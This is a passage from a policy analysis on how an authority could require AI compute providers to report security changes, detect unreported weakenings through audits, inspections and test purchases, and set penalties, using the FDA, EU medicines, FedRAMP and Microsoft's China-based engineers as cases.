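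| Physical security | Change camera supplier | No report | Start at once | Each duty would cost more than the harm it prevents |
| Customer verification | Rely on resellers | Prior approval | No change until the authority agrees | A barred buyer can look for the least careful reseller and keep any model it trains |
| Customer verification | Accept scans | Notice afterwards | Within 10 days | The provider can recheck and close accounts |

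The result for the guards is the least certain. Approval would be worth more than it costs, but advance notice is the better choice because it is much cheaper. If the expected harm were just over 25% higher, approval would be better. Nobody can estimate harm that precisely, so an authority could reasonably choose either duty.

### Who classifies a change

Few providers would do these calculations for every change, and one that did could choose numbers that give the result it wants. An authority could instead apply the rule to common types of change and publish the results as a list. Medicines regulators already sort changes in a similar way. They also deal with companies that keep adjusting something a regulator has approved.

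Under US rules in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a drug company assesses each manufacturing change itself. If the change has a "substantial potential" to harm the drug's quality, the company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it distributes the product. If the potential is moderate, it notifies the agency at least 30 days before distribution. It lists changes with minimal potential in an annual report.

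A provider knows its own systems and can classify a change immediately, while an authority classifying thousands of changes would cause delays. But the provider benefits from choosing a lighter duty, as the loosened firewall rule showed under FedRAMP's classes. The US drug rule limits this by letting the FDA require approval for a change that a company submitted under a 30-day notice.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008* (2008) also covers changes that nobody anticipated. By default these go into the middle class, so the company notifies the authority and waits 30 days, but the authority can require prior approval instead. A company unsure how to classify a change can ask the authority, which must give a recommendation within 60 days. New classifications are then added to the general guidelines so that later companies don't have to ask.

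The same default would suit compute providers, although some harmless new ideas would have to wait a month. It wouldn't help with changes that a provider wrongly puts in the "no report" class, since the authority would never see them. Providers should at least have to keep a dated record of every change they put in that class, with reasons.

### Silence at the deadline

Automatic acceptance after a deadline, as in the NRC's rule on quality assurance, can let changes take effect without anyone at the authority reading them. Treating silence as refusal prevents this but delays providers' changes when the authority has a backlog.

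Under the EU medicines rule, whether a regulator's silence counts as approval depends on the risk of the change. A change in the middle risk class counts as accepted after 30 days without an unfavorable opinion. A major change needs a decision from the lead authority, normally within 60 days, although other countries' authorities are treated as accepting that decision if they don't object in time. The time limit pauses while the company answers questions, so even a firm deadline can be extended.

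This split makes sense for compute providers too. Suppose a 60-day review of the two-person rule costs $1 million and the cost rises in proportion to the wait. Advance notice would then be the better choice only if the authority took more than about a year. For a change that needs approval because the harm is permanent, a late answer is therefore usually better than automatic consent. If the authority misses its deadline, the case could go to a more senior official.

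An authority can require approval for a change and still rarely refuse it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes from an economic model that authorization should be lenient wherever regulators use it. An authority can also reduce the number of changes awaiting a decision by approving a test in advance. US drug companies can submit a protocol that lists the studies and results needed to show that a type of change is safe. Once the FDA approves it, the company may qualify for a lighter duty when it makes such a change. A compute provider could similarly get approval for a mock-intrusion test and then need only give notice when it replaces guards at sites that pass.

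### Urgent security fixes

If the law lets a provider under attack act first, providers may call too many changes urgent. In the FCA review, emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. Firms with more old technology tended to make more of them, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean a firm is avoiding review. Emergency changes led to new incidents slightly less often than other changes, though an incident was often already open when they were made, which may have hidden some failures.

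The EU medicines rule lets a company restrict the use of a medicine immediately if there is a risk to public health. The company must inform the authorities at once, and the restriction stands unless they object within 24 hours. The company must submit a full application within 15 days of the start of the restriction. A similar deadline would solve a problem with FedRAMP's emergency exception, which doesn't say when the late paperwork is due.

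The medicines provision covers steps that make a product's use safer, but a security fix can also remove protection. A provider that has to switch off its login records during an attack should be able to do so immediately, tell the authority within 24 hours, and either turn them back on within 15 days or apply to keep them off. A fix that only adds protection needs no such deadline. The argument against a fixed 15 days is that some repairs take longer, and a provider that rushes to meet the deadline may bring back the flaw.

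### Adding up small changes

Measuring from a fixed starting point shows how far security has fallen, but an authority still has to decide when the total decline justifies a review. Suppose a provider makes ten small cuts to security, each with an expected harm of $300,000. Requiring approval for a cut would cost $200,000 and prevent half of its expected harm, or $150,000, so no single cut justifies it. But if one review of all ten costs $400,000 and prevents half of their combined $3 million in expected harm, or $1.5 million, the review is justified.

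The medicines rule wouldn't catch this, because changes submitted together follow the procedure for the most serious of them, so a bundle of minor changes remains minor however many it contains. A running total would work better, but it can be unfair inside a company. The team whose change crosses the limit has to wait for the review, even if other teams used up most of the allowance. Adding up the harm from each change can also understate the combined harm if two cuts weaken security layers that back each other up.

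A low trigger for reporting catches more changes but produces more paperwork. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) faced this objection over a bill that makes data center companies report changes in their ownership. Its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) reports that several respondents argued a 5% change in ownership may not affect who controls a company. The ministry kept the 5% trigger because it wanted to see significant ownership changes and because other important industries use the same figure, but it promised simpler reporting where control stays the same. A running total could work the same way. The provider would report each small cut in one line and give a full explanation only when the total crosses the limit.

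### Should small providers be exempt?

Singapore's bill also licenses providers for security, but it exempts smaller ones. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) sets the threshold for data centers at 10 megawatts for computing equipment, and for cloud companies at an average of S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore. The ministry chose these levels to cover companies whose disruption would significantly affect the country's economy and society. Parliament passed the bill on October 7, 2026, and The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers cross the threshold.

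An exemption for small providers makes sense if a provider's size is a good guide to the harm it could cause. A $200,000 review is trivial for a large cloud provider but could cost a small one its profit for the year. Some members of Singapore's parliament also worried that the new requirements would drive investment to neighboring countries.

A provider's size indicates fairly well how much harm an outage would do, but it is a poor guide to the harm from theft, since a copy of a model's weights fits on a handful of drives. Size can also be a poor guide to which providers should verify their customers. An Nvidia H100 with its share of a server uses very roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt data center could run more than 7,000 of them, while the US rule on remote access abroad applies from about 760. Barred buyers would also have a reason to look for exempt providers, and a revenue threshold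 that counts only local users could miss a company that rents its chips mainly to foreigners.

Singapore also excludes data centers that a company uses only for its own purposes, while the UK bill would cover them at 10 megawatts or more. This exclusion is hard to justify for AI, because a developer may keep its most valuable models in such a data center.

A separate threshold for each risk would be better. Any provider that stores the weights of a highly capable model would have to report any change that weakens their protection, however small its data center. Duties on customer verification would start at a certain amount of rentable computing power, and duties aimed at outages could start at a certain number of megawatts, as in Singapore. Separate thresholds are more complicated than a single size limit. A small provider also may not know what its customers store, so the law could require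 developers to tell a provider before placing a highly capable model's weights on its machines.

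## Checking whether changes are reported

A provider usually knows about changes to its own security, but an authority knows only what the provider chooses to report. The authority therefore cannot distinguish a provider that dropped a control without reporting it from one that changed nothing. For a reporting duty to work, the authority needs ways to find unreported changes.

A provider could weaken its security four times in a year and report none of the changes. It could delete the rule that two people must approve access to stored model weights. An engineer could lengthen the timer for replacing encryption keys from 90 days to 900, managers could leave two of the six guard posts empty on many nights, and the sales team could stop asking new customers who owns them.

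| Method | Approval rule deleted | Key timer lengthened | Guard posts left empty | Ownership questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of policies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audit of change records | If someone logged it | If someone logged it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Automated reports of settings | If software enforces the rule | Yes | No | No |
| Site inspection | Perhaps, by watching a login | No | Yes, if unannounced | No |
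| Test purchase | No | No | No | Yes |

Whistleblowers and investigations after an incident could reveal any of the four, but an authority can't schedule either.

### Dated copies of policies

The cheapest method is to require the provider to file a dated copy of each policy with the authority, and a new copy whenever the text changes. Software can mark every difference between two versions, so a deleted approval rule would be easy to see. The provider also couldn't claim later that the rule never existed.

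Full copies could leak to attackers, just as detailed notices could. To avoid this, the provider keeps the policy and sends the authority only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. An official who later asks for the March version computes the hash of the file the provider hands over. If it matches the hash sent in March, the text is genuine.

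The authority should accept only one current hash for each policy. Otherwise, a provider could lodge hashes of a strict policy and a lax one on the same day and later produce whichever policy suits it. The provider should also add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. Without it, someone who had an old copy of the policy and obtained the new hash could test guesses about what changed, such as whether "six guards" had become "four guards".

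Neither a hash nor a full copy of the policy shows whether staff follow it. A genuine, up-to-date document can also omit the most important fact.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These were general cloud systems, not AI clusters, but Microsoft had to file security plans for them, so the case tests how much an authority can learn from such a plan.

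The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by having Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise its foreign engineers. The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers did. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that if someone ran a harmful program under a name like "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea".

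ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. The 125-page plan described "escorted access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. Under this arrangement, a screened operator would escort any unscreened person who needed access. The plan did not mention China, and it left out that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad and that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The department's IT agency reviewed the plan and accepted it.

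Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort arrangement and that the government had approved it. That is partly right, because the plan disclosed that escorts existed but not where the engineers were. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said he hadn't known about the practice and called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Comparing versions of the plan would probably not have helped, because Microsoft said its filings had used similar wording about escorts for years. The company could apparently have moved the work from one country to another without changing that wording. An authority would learn more by asking which countries people can administer the systems from, how many people do so, and who employs them. A change in any answer would require a new filing. However, officials can ask only about risks they have thought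 of, which is the weakness Sherman described.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud systems the same week the story came out. In August, ProPublica reported that the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit, and begun investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the program "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. In December, a new law barred anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). The reporting established a serious risk, but it did not establish that any engineer had stolen data.

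The Justice Department had a similar experience with GCC High, Microsoft's office software for sensitive government work. A department employee told ProPublica that officials learned about the China-based engineers from its reporting. Microsoft acknowledged that its written plan for the department hadn't mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. If Microsoft had disclosed this in a dated filing, the question could be settled without relying on memory.

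### Auditing the change log

An auditor can go beyond the written policy and examine the provider's change log, the record of what staff altered, when and on whose authority. Auditors rarely have time to read every entry, so they take a sample. Suppose the log for the year contains 400 changes, including all four unreported weakenings, and the auditor picks 40 at random. The sample leaves out 360 of the 400 entries, so the first weakening escapes with a chance of 360/400. If it does, the second escapes with a chance of 359/399, and so on. The chance of finding at least one is

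$$1 - \frac{360}{400} \times \frac{359}{399} \times \frac{358}{398} \times \frac{357}{397} \approx 0.35$$

To raise the chance to 90%, the auditor would have to sample about 175 entries, nearly half the log.

A clean audit of this size is therefore weak evidence that a provider is hiding nothing. If an authority initially sees a 50% chance that the provider is hiding four weakenings and a 50% chance that it is hiding none, a clean sample of 40 should lower the first probability only to about 40%.

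An auditor is much more likely to find a weakening by sampling from the types of change most likely to include one. If 80 log entries are labeled as affecting access, guards or customer checks, and all four weakenings are among them, a random sample of 40 of those entries will include at least one weakening 94% of the time. But the provider's own staff usually label the entries, and someone who wants to hide a weakening can label it as maintenance. An auditor could therefore take most of the sample from the entries labeled as affecting security and the rest from the other entries in the log.

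These figures also hold only if the auditor recognizes a change that weakens security on seeing it. An entry such as "key timer updated" looks harmless unless it gives the old and new values.

Records of exceptions are easier to check because the auditor can count them all. If a policy allows one person to approve access in an emergency, software can compare the number of emergency logins with the number of emergencies. If there were two hundred such logins in a year with three emergencies, the provider would need to explain why.

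None of this works for changes that nobody logged. Managers who leave guard posts empty, or a sales team that stops asking a question, may see nothing to record. If only two of the four weakenings are in the log, a sample of 40 entries finds at least one of them only about 19% of the time. If none of the four is in the log, the auditor won't find them even by reading every entry.

### Comparing the log with actual settings

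To find unlogged changes, the auditor needs to compare the log with a second source, the settings themselves. Applying every change logged since January 1 to that day's settings should produce the settings on April 1. Any remaining difference is an unrecorded change. If the two sets of settings differ in 410 places and logged changes account for 398 of them, the auditor can investigate all 12 of the others, which is far less work than sampling 175 log entries.

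This finds the key timer whether or not the engineer logged it, but it misses a control that someone switches off and restores between readings. If a control is off for three days and the auditor takes one reading a week, the chance of catching it is three in seven. A daily reading would always catch it.

The same idea works for controls that have no settings. An auditor can compare the guard roster with payroll and door records, or the number of new customers with the number of completed ownership checks. If a provider opened 500 accounts and completed 350 checks, the auditor can see that 150 are missing even if nobody recorded a decision to stop doing them.

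Software could take these readings continuously and report the results to the authority. FedRAMP's machine-readable notices contain what a provider writes about a change, not readings from its machines. To avoid giving attackers a list of weak settings, the software could report only whether each system still matches its approved configuration.

According to ProPublica, rules the Defense Department issued in September 2025 require cloud providers to keep logs on the remaining foreign engineers. The logs must identify the escort, the engineer and the engineer's country, and record the commands they run and the settings they change. The record of settings is probably the most useful part, because an auditor, like the escort, couldn't tell what a script did from a name like "fix_servers.sh".

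The provider controls the systems that produce all of these records, so an administrator with enough access could falsify them. Hardware might eventually make this harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that once a design for secure, verifiable computing exists, governments could require it in certain data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves an AI cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. These recordings would be raw evidence of how a cluster was used, and others would have to judge whether that use was allowed. They could help investigate whether files left a cluster, but they wouldn't reveal physical security lapses such as an empty guard post.

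### Who pays the auditor

FedRAMP lets a provider choose and pay the firm that assesses it. Microsoft hired Kratos, and a former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was "paying for the outcome you want". Kratos denied this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent body. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards.

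ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on confidentially any doubts they were unwilling to put in their official reports, which suggests that the program saw a problem with those reports. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that Kratos and another firm, Coalfire, did so in 2020, admitting that it had been difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. Kratos stands by its official assessment and says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft says it always responded to the assessors' requests.

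If the reviewer is right, the assessors noticed what was missing but did not feel free to report it openly. An authority could address this by assigning auditors itself and charging providers a fee to pay for them. It could also require auditors to send it their findings directly, with a list of everything they requested but did not receive. The second step is cheaper and would be useful even if providers still chose their own auditors.

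Paying auditors differently would not have solved every problem in this case. FedRAMP's reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High and still lacked diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. A later team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging its security. FedRAMP approved the product in December 2024 anyway, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft said its products met the government's requirements and that it had never received the negative assessment. An authority over AI compute could end up in the same position if the government depended on a provider whose security the authority could not confirm.

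Company staff can also mislead an independent auditor. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Accenture employee over a cloud platform used by the US Army and other agencies. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, the indictment alleges that she obstructed federal auditors and falsely claimed that the platform had the required security controls. She also allegedly told others to hide the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

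### Inspections and penetration tests

A provider can stage a demonstration more easily than it can disguise a site from an inspector who arrives unannounced. To check changes to a nuclear plant's security plan, US inspectors walk the site and interview guards. An inspector at a data center could do the same and count the guards on duty. If posts are empty on a third of nights, one surprise visit has a 33% chance of finding this, and three visits on separate nights have about a 70% chance. With a week's warning, the provider could fill every post for the night of the visit.

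In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into the building or the network. This measures how well security works in practice, regardless of what is written in the documents, and can expose weaknesses that nobody at the company knew about. It is worse at showing that security has declined. Suppose a site used to stop 80% of intruders and now stops 60%. In ten tests, the weakened site would still stop eight or more about 17% of the time, while a site that had not changed would stop six or fewer about 12% of the time. Comparing this year's ten tests with last year's ten would be even less reliable, because chance affects both results.

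Tests on live systems can also interrupt customers' work, so an authority can't run hundreds of them. They are most useful for confirming a suspicion raised by the log or the settings.

### Undercover customers

A test purchase is the equivalent of a penetration test for customer verification. The authority sets up a company with a hidden owner whom the provider should refuse, and the company tries to rent chips. If the provider accepts the company, the authority cancels the order.

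A few attempts are enough to detect a large decline. Suppose good checks catch 90% of such buyers and neglected checks catch 20%. If the authority makes five independent attempts and investigates when two or more succeed, it would investigate a provider with neglected checks more than 99% of the time and one with good checks about 8% of the time. It should repeat the test through each reseller.

The undercover company needs plausible documents and a payment history to be convincing, and officials would probably need legal authority to use false identities. Providers may also learn to recognize the tests. A failed test doesn't show when the checks became weak, or whether they were ever strong, so the authority would have to look at earlier policies or test results to establish that the provider had weakened its checks without reporting it.

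### Whistleblowers

The case of Microsoft's engineers began with a company insider, not an audit. In ProPublica's podcast, reporter Renee Dudley recalls that a Microsoft source mentioned the arrangement while they were discussing another story, and that she thought it sounded too far-fetched to be true. She then found patents related to the practice and a job advertisement for escorts, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. Officials could have found the same public documents if they had known what to search for.

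Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a practice that many people know about. If 50 employees know that a security policy was weakened, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If only two engineers know that someone changed a timer, the chance is about 2%. Even a widely known practice can stay hidden for a long time.

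An authority is more likely to learn of unreported changes if it offers a confidential way to report them and protects people who use it from dismissal. The protection should cover contractors, because they may staff the guard posts or, as at Microsoft, supervise access to the systems. It should also allow anyone making a report to show the authority confidential documents. An angry employee may exaggerate, so officials would still need to check each report by looking at logs or settings or by visiting the site.

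### Tracing back after an incident

After a break-in, investigators can trace the damage back to the decision that allowed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned this way that Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys. Such investigations can uncover changes that weakened security but that no notice or audit recorded. However, they come too late to prevent the harm and cover only weaknesses that contributed to a known incident.

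Checking also depends on records surviving. If intruders go unnoticed for eight months and the provider keeps its logs for six, the evidence of how they got in may be gone. A cut in how long a provider keeps logs therefore deserves particular attention, because it weakens security and can also hide other weakenings. Keeping copies in a system that the provider's ordinary administrators can't edit would make the logs harder to destroy.

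### Methods from proposed AI agreements

Checking compliance with international agreements on AI is a harder version of this problem, because the party hiding something may be a government. Two works published in 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, combine many of the same methods, including inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements taken on and around the chips.

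*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven use on-site inspectors, six allow challenge inspections (visits that inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation), and five protect whistleblowers. Only two have compute providers verify their customers. These proposals aim mainly to detect forbidden uses of chips, so their methods would need adapting. For example, a camera that shows whether anyone has tampered with a rack could also record whether guards patrol the hall.

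Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known sites remains feasible even as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, but finding hidden sites does not. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them but located facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

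For a reporting duty, this suggests starting with the owners. The authority could identify a company from its chip purchases and require a list of all its sites, which inspectors could compare with electricity use and building permits. Companies that rent out chips are hard to hide completely because they have to find customers, but a small cluster that a developer builds for itself could be much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not legal and commercial obstacles, which may be larger for routine inspections of private companies.

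### Checking without reading customers' data

An authority can check most security controls without seeing what customers store or compute. To confirm that two people approved access to a model's weights, an auditor needs their names and the time, but not the weights. Key timers, guard rosters and camera settings belong to the provider. Checking customer verification is more sensitive because the files contain identity documents and ownership details, but the authority can use test purchases to check the process without opening a real customer's file.

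US law probably draws a similar line. Lu's "Compute Monitoring" (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025) examines how far the government could require cloud providers to report on their customers. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't protect information people voluntarily give to a company. In a 1979 case about telephones, the Court distinguished the numbers a caller dialed, which the phone company recorded for its own business, from the contents of the call. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer bought like the dialed numbers, and encrypted files like the contents of the call. Courts have not yet settled this for cloud computing.

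A provider can't necessarily avoid the issue by searching customers' files itself. If it has no reason of its own for the search, a court may treat it as acting for the government. Customers may have agreed to some monitoring in the terms of service, but courts disagree about whether that removes their protection. The standard terms of the three largest cloud providers also stress that customers control their data.

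Lu also argues that a law forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to write code that contradicts their promises of privacy. Others argue that purely functional code isn't protected speech. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it.

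These limits hinder a policy authority less than they would hinder an authority trying to find out what customers' models can do. Lu describes a trade-off between information that is easy to collect and information that is closely linked to risk. For security policies, the two largely overlap, since a missing guard or an old key is both easy to record and directly relevant to risk.

Lu thinks courts would usually accept a duty to report purely factual, uncontroversial information if complying isn't too burdensome, but might be stricter about a duty to make subjective assessments. By that reasoning, the law could safely require a provider to report that it now patrols every four hours instead of every hour. A requirement to state that the change makes the site less secure would be easier to challenge in court, so the authority might do better to collect the facts and make that judgment itself.

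## Enforcing the duty

A provider can breach a reporting or approval duty in three ways. It can weaken a control without reporting it, send a notice that is false or too vague to use, or make a change that the authority has refused. The same penalty wouldn't suit both an unreported change and an overridden refusal, because only the first can happen by accident.

### Matching remedies to breaches

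When a provider weakens a control without reporting it, the most urgent remedy is an order to restore the old control, or one equally strong, until the authority has assessed the change. The order should allow an equivalent because the old control may have had problems. For example, ordering Microsoft to resume replacing its signing keys by hand might have caused another outage like the one that led it to stop.

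Some controls also take time to restore. A provider that has dismissed its night guards may need months to hire and vet new ones. In such cases, the order should set a deadline and require a compensating measure until the control is restored.

If a provider repeatedly fails to report changes, the authority could require approval for every significant change for a year, as FedRAMP can for providers under a corrective action plan. The provider would then no longer decide which changes count as weakenings. But if a site makes one significant change a week and each takes 20 hours to review, the reviews would take about 1,040 hours a year. The authority could reduce the work by requiring approval only for changes to the kind of control that the provider had failed to report on.

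The authority can treat an empty notice, such as "We have updated our access policy", as if it had never arrived, so the provider still has to meet the original deadline. A false notice is more serious because it can stop officials from looking further. If a provider reports that new cameras cover every entrance when two entrances have none, an official who believes the notice has no reason to send an inspector.

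Personal certification can discourage false notices. A named executive signs each notice, or a yearly statement that the provider has reported every weakening, and faces punishment for knowingly signing a false one. An executive who has to sign will probably ask for evidence first. However, no executive can check thousands of changes, and one who wants to avoid punishment may prefer not to ask. The law should therefore treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

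When a provider makes a change that the authority has refused, the authority doesn't have to prove that the provider knew about the duty. A daily fine works well because the total grows until the provider complies. If the change saves $2 million a year, or about $5,500 a day, any daily fine above that amount makes continued defiance unprofitable.

| Breach | What the authority has to show | First remedy | If deliberate or repeated |
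|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening without notice | The control changed and no notice arrived | Restore the control and file the notice | Fine, then a period in which every change needs approval |
| False or empty notice | The notice was untrue or left out required facts | Correct the notice, with an executive's signature | Larger fine, loss of the security certificate |
| Going ahead after refusal | The authority refused and the provider made the change anyway | Restore the control, with a daily fine until it does | Loss of export permission, exclusion from public contracts |

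### The enforcement terms of the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's dormant proposal on Customer Identification Programs (CIPs) shows what enforcement could look like for one type of policy. A provider would have ten days to supply a written CIP on request, whether its own or a foreign reseller's, and would have to resubmit any CIP that fell short.

The department could also assess providers' compliance, deciding when and how at its "sole discretion". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department would choose providers by risk, such as those whose services foreign hackers were likely to use or those that had not submitted a certification. It could repeat the assessments every year, check later that a provider had fixed any problems, and request an audit of the provider's procedures. The proposal doesn't specify who would conduct the audit or pay for it.

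After an assessment, the department could recommend fixes. If the provider ignored them, the department would have a reason to assess it again. If the department issued a formal notice or order instead, failing to comply would be a violation.

Other violations include failing to maintain a CIP, failing to submit a required report, and making false statements to the department. A provider's statements would count as continuing in effect until it reported a change. Suppose a provider truthfully certifies in January that it checks passports by live video, then stops in March without reporting it. The January statement would apparently become false, so the department could penalize the provider both for a false statement and for failing to report the change.

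The proposal has no penalty for changing a CIP after a refusal, because the department wouldn't approve or refuse such changes. The closest equivalent is a ban on serving a foreign customer in defiance of the department's directions.

Penalties would come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law the proposal is based on. Before imposing a civil penalty, the Commerce Department would have to explain it in writing and give the provider 30 days to object. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. For willful violations, a court could impose a fine of up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years.

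The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of a fixed amount and twice the value of the transaction behind the violation. In January 2025 the Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC, raised the fixed amount from $368,136 to $377,700. It is still $377,700 because the White House budget office, OMB, canceled the usual inflation increase for 2026 in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A government shutdown had left OMB without the price data needed to calculate the increase.

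### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a provider that weighs costs and benefits only if

$$d \times F > G$$

Here $d$ is the chance of detection, $F$ is the penalty and $G$ is what the provider gains from the breach. Suppose a provider saves $2 million through four unreported weakenings, and an audit of its change log has a 35% chance of finding at least one:

$$F > \frac{\$2\text{ million}}{0.35} \approx \$5.7\text{ million}$$

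The fixed maximum under IEEPA is about a fifteenth of that. A provider facing a single $377,700 penalty would pay about $132,000 on average and gain almost $1.9 million. Even if the authority were certain to catch it, the provider would gain $1.6 million.

If the authority fined the provider separately for each of the four weakenings, the maximum would be about $1.5 million, still far too low. The authority would need 16 violations to fine the provider more than $5.7 million. It could reach that number in 16 days if each day without notice counted as a separate violation, but the proposal doesn't include such a rule.

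The alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, may work better for customer verification. If a provider drops its ownership checks and then rents $3 million of computing to a barred buyer, the maximum might be $6 million. But if lawmakers extended the same penalties to physical security, an unreported cut in guards would be hard to tie to a transaction.

A law meant to deter violations that save providers large sums would therefore need a higher maximum penalty, such as a multiple of what the provider saved. Better detection helps but isn't enough, because even with a 90% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $2.2 million, nearly six times the fixed maximum.

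The necessary penalty also depends on the breach. If a reassuring but false notice cuts the chance of detection from 35% to 10%, the penalty has to rise from $5.7 million to $20 million. When a provider makes a change that the authority has refused, officials already know which change to look for. If this gives them a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives a penalty of only $2.2 million, even though this is the most defiant of the three breaches. The penalty should be higher than that, because the authority has already judged the change to be harmful.

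Delay also weakens deterrence. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a penalty due in seven years as about half as large as one due today, so the penalty would have to be about $11 million to deter it from pursuing the same $2 million saving.

Fines on a company may not affect the person who made the decision. If a manager expects a $50,000 bonus for saving the company $2 million and has a 35% chance of being caught, a personal penalty of about $143,000 would be enough to deter them. This is one argument for holding executives responsible for what they sign.

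Deterrence can also backfire when a provider discovers its own mistake. If the penalty for reporting late is the same as for getting caught, the provider may as well stay silent and hope to avoid detection. With a $6 million penalty and a 35% chance of detection, silence costs it $2.1 million on average. A much smaller penalty for late but voluntary reports, such as $50,000, would give it a good reason to report the mistake.

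### Settlements over security in government contracts

US prosecutors already recover money from companies that break security promises to the government. They mostly use the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers.

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold federal agencies systems with security flaws between 2016 and 2023 and falsely claimed that the software met recognized security standards. The former Illumina director who brought the case received $1.9 million.

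In June 2026 a much smaller company, the defense contractor LOGZONE, agreed to pay $507,144. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes allegations that the company failed to put required security controls in place on two Navy contracts for almost four years. A government assessment uncovered the problem and scored the company at -170 on a scale from -203 to 110. Even this settlement exceeds the fixed maximum penalty for one violation under IEEPA.

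Both settlements resolved allegations, and no court found either company liable. They also show that the government can act before a disaster. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the Justice Department bases these cases on the contract and argues that it can bring them even if no hacker got in. A reporting duty should work the same way, because an authority that had to prove a theft before imposing a penalty would usually act too late.

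Hogan Lovells counts seven such settlements in 2025, and National Law Review puts the year's recoveries from cybersecurity cases at more than $50 million. If both figures cover the same cases, the average is about $7 million, which would be enough for deterrence in the example above. But the companies' savings are unknown, so the average doesn't show whether the penalties were large enough to deter them.

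Raytheon and Nightwing, which bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million over alleged security failures on Defense Department contracts. Half of this was restitution, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*. If a company's gain equals the restitution, paying twice that amount deters it only when the chance of detection is above 50%. The False Claims Act allows courts to award three times the government's loss, which would lower that threshold to about 33%. However, the contractor's gain may differ from the government's loss.

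Nightwing had to join the settlement even though the alleged failures occurred before it bought the business. A similar rule for compute providers would stop a company from escaping a penalty by selling a data center. It would also give buyers a reason to examine the site's record of changes before the sale.

These cases can take many years. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reports that Health Net Federal Services and its parent Centene agreed in February 2025 to pay about $11.3 million over false security certifications. According to The Record, the alleged conduct dated from 2015 to 2018, and the companies dispute some of the allegations. By then, any manager who had saved money by delaying security work could have collected several years of bonuses.

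Whistleblowers can make detection more likely. The whistleblower in the Raytheon case, a former director of engineering, received about $1.5 million, or 18% of the settlement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If a reward doubled the yearly chance that each of 50 employees reports a weakening of security policy from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 39% to about 64%. The penalty needed to deter a weakening that saves $2 million would then fall from $5.1 million to $3.1 million.

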